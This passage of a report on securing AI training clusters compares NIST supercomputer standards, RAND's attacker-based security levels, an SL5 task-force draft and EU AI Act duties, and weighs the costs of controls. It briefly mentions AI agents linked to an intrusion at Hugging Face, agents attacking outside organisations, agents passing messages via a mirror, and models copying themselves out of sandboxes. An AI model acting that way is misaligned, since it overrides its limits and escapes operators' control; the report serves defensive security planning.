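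Training clusters have many shared weak points, where one compromise can defeat several controls at once. An attacker with root on a node can get past its file permissions, login rules and monitoring sensor. One stolen administrator password may let an attacker change both the firewall and the sandbox settings. OpenAI now places network limits on high-risk jobs at two levels, but the second level adds less protection if the same people, accounts or software control both.

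Designers can reduce common causes of failure by mixing suppliers and types of control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting links between sites with two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. It also proposes physically limiting the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold the weights, so that the limit still applies if the software defences fail.

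The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. They can also mislead, since attackers look for weak points and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.0125 per cent chance of success, 10,000 agents trying once each would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice a flaw usually works every time or not at all, so an agent that finds one that works can pass it to the rest.

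### What NIST recommends for schedulers, credentials and logs

A site can compare its own design with published standards. NIST has two for supercomputers. Special Publication 800-223, a guide, became final in February 2024. Special Publication 800-234, a set of tailored rules, came out as a draft in May 2025 and became final on 4 May 2026. It starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline of general security controls and adapts 60 of its controls to supercomputers (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The details below come from the 2025 draft.

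For schedulers, Guo and colleagues recommend limiting users to their assigned nodes, separating administrators' routes to the management zone from users' routes, and clearing GPUs before the next user gets them. A tester can check these controls in an afternoon by trying to break each rule.

The advice on credentials is looser. Users need a second proof of identity when they enter the cluster and again if they switch to another account. The draft allows logins that never expire for running jobs if other measures compensate, but requires normal re-authentication for administrators. It keeps NIST's general rule on cryptographic keys and adds no advice for supercomputers, although a cluster that uses MUNGE has a copy of its most powerful key on every node.

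The draft's logging priorities suit training clusters poorly. It puts the management zone first, the access zone second, and storage and the compute nodes last, because thousands of nodes recording the same event can slow the system down. This order makes sense if the main danger is a stolen administrator's account. But an agent in a sandbox does most of its work on a compute node, so a site that followed the order strictly would keep the fewest records where it most needs them. Guo and colleagues do advise sites to match their logging to their own risks, and warn that nodes without disks lose their records if the central collector fails.

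The older guide is less specific. NIST describes it as a conceptual guide, not a checklist, but it strongly recommends separate physical networks and cleaning nodes between jobs. It also warned in 2024 that a proxy connecting users on a private network to the internet can be a security risk, and OpenAI's mirror had much the same role two years later.

Neither publication fully covers these clusters. The draft says that a system with several tenants may need its own set of rules, which a site could base on the two publications. NIST is also preparing voluntary rules for AI systems in general. They were at an early stage at the start of 2026, when NIST was asking for comments by 13 February on an outline for one of them.

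### Levels defined by the attacker

RAND instead began with who might attack. It sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, then described a security level to match each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should have a plausible chance of stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. RAND's feasibility ratings for each attack are rough averages of experts' opinions, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The ratings are useful as informed judgement, but they are not measurements. The report also covers only the theft or copying of weights, so a company could reach a high level and still have agents that attack outside organisations, as in July 2026, without taking any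 weights.

Unpublished methods need separate treatment because somebody can give away an important idea in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five further levels of protection. RAND presents these levels as a description of what protection would take, not as instructions.

The most detailed work on level 5 comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the whole development network behind an air gap. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that can read the most valuable models, and only tested, signed code may run there. Two people must approve any operation on the weights.

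Under this arrangement, the researcher in the earlier examples could not open a notebook inside an enclave, and every change to her pretraining code would have to be tested and signed first. Experiments that AI models write and run would stay outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. An air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, though they might still have left messages for one another on a mirror inside it.

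The draft, version 0.1, mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider but contains no measures specific to them, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with those against such models. It also identifies gaps that a company can't close alone. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on the main processor, and the makers of such chips don't promise protection against physical attack. The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

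### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that can lead to a fine. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

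It is hard to test whether security is "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and criminals from outside. They also commit to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, limit who and what can read them, and use sandboxes to make it harder for a model to copy itself out. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. They report serious cybersecurity breaches to the Commission's AI Office within five days.

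An inspector could check the register against the scheduler's records and the storage system, which would be a good test of whether a company knows where its checkpoints are. Under the code, the company decides how to design the scheduler, how long tokens last and which mirror to use.

| Text | Who must follow it | What a tester can check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2024 guide | Nobody | Little, since it describes principles | Nobody in particular |
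| Guo and colleagues' final rules | Voluntary outside the US government | Most settings, such as access to nodes | The operator, or assessors it appoints |
| RAND's levels for weights | Nobody | Individual measures, but hardly the claim to stop a state | Nobody in particular |
| Thiergart and colleagues' draft | Nobody | Many measures, such as signed code and the air gap | The company's own security chief approves its facilities |
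| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Whether protection is "adequate", which needs judgement | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Registers, access lists and reports | The AI Office |

The most demanding document is therefore voluntary, and the legally binding one leaves most of the detail to the companies. US federal agencies must apply NIST's general baseline to their own systems, but private AI companies don't have to. For now, customers and regulators can learn more about a cluster's security from the results of specific tests than from a claim that it has reached a security level. Useful results would include how many points one job could reach before and after a change, and whether outside testers got further than the graph showed was possible.

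### What protection costs and what a breach costs

Security controls take time from both people and machines. If 300 researchers each lose ten minutes a day to extra logins and approvals, they lose 11,000 hours over 220 working days, the work of about six full-time people. If a control also slows every job by 1 per cent, the cluster loses the equivalent of 87.6 hours of running time a year.

A breach can idle the machines too. A two-week stop loses 336 hours, nearly as much as four years of that 1 per cent slowdown. Such a stop is realistic, since OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold more than five weeks after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. But because the slowdown is certain and the stop is not, the control would have to lower the yearly chance of a two-week stop by about 26 percentage points to save as much computing time as it uses. Few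 controls are likely to do that, so slowing every job has to be justified by the other losses it would prevent.

Those losses are hard to price. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief would save these sums. The owner would still have the weights but would lose an advantage over competitors, which could be worth more or less than the cost of training.

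A break-even calculation avoids guessing how likely a breach is. Suppose a control costs $2 million a year in staff time and lost computing. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $200 million breach by one percentage point, or of a $20 million breach by ten points. It can never pay for itself if the worst outcome is a $1 million bill for stolen computing time, which is roughly what one company lost to a hijacked AI account. The same control can therefore be worth its cost for final weights but not for a student's experiments.

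These sums include only the company's own losses. RAND argues that the theft of a frontier model may also endanger the public, and a company that ignores this risk will spend too little on security. But strict controls may slow useful research, including safety research, and a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Researchers also tend to work around rules they find unbearable, for example by sharing a key.

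A site can reduce the overhead of some security checks with little loss of protection. Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of heavy data traffic so that the original flow is undisturbed. This inspection can raise an alarm but can't block anything, which is acceptable for incoming public datasets but less so for traffic leaving the cluster. They also suggest scanning only one node for known flaws when many are identical. This finds flaws that all the nodes share but misses any change an intruder has made to an unscanned node.

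None of the changes in the worked example slows a running job either. Narrowing the controller's role takes an engineer some days of reading code and testing, and researchers may never notice. It is sensible to make all changes of this kind before adding any control that slows the GPUs, and then to limit the slow controls to the few jobs that can read final weights.

Companies can't put off level 5 in the same way, because the buildings and chips it needs take years to order and make. The task force therefore wants them to prepare early, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for the same purpose. Early preparation costs money even if nobody ever needs level 5, but researchers don't have to work under its restrictions until the switch. The expense seems reasonable for a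 company that expects to train models worth a state's full effort to attack, but a university running a cluster has better uses for the money.
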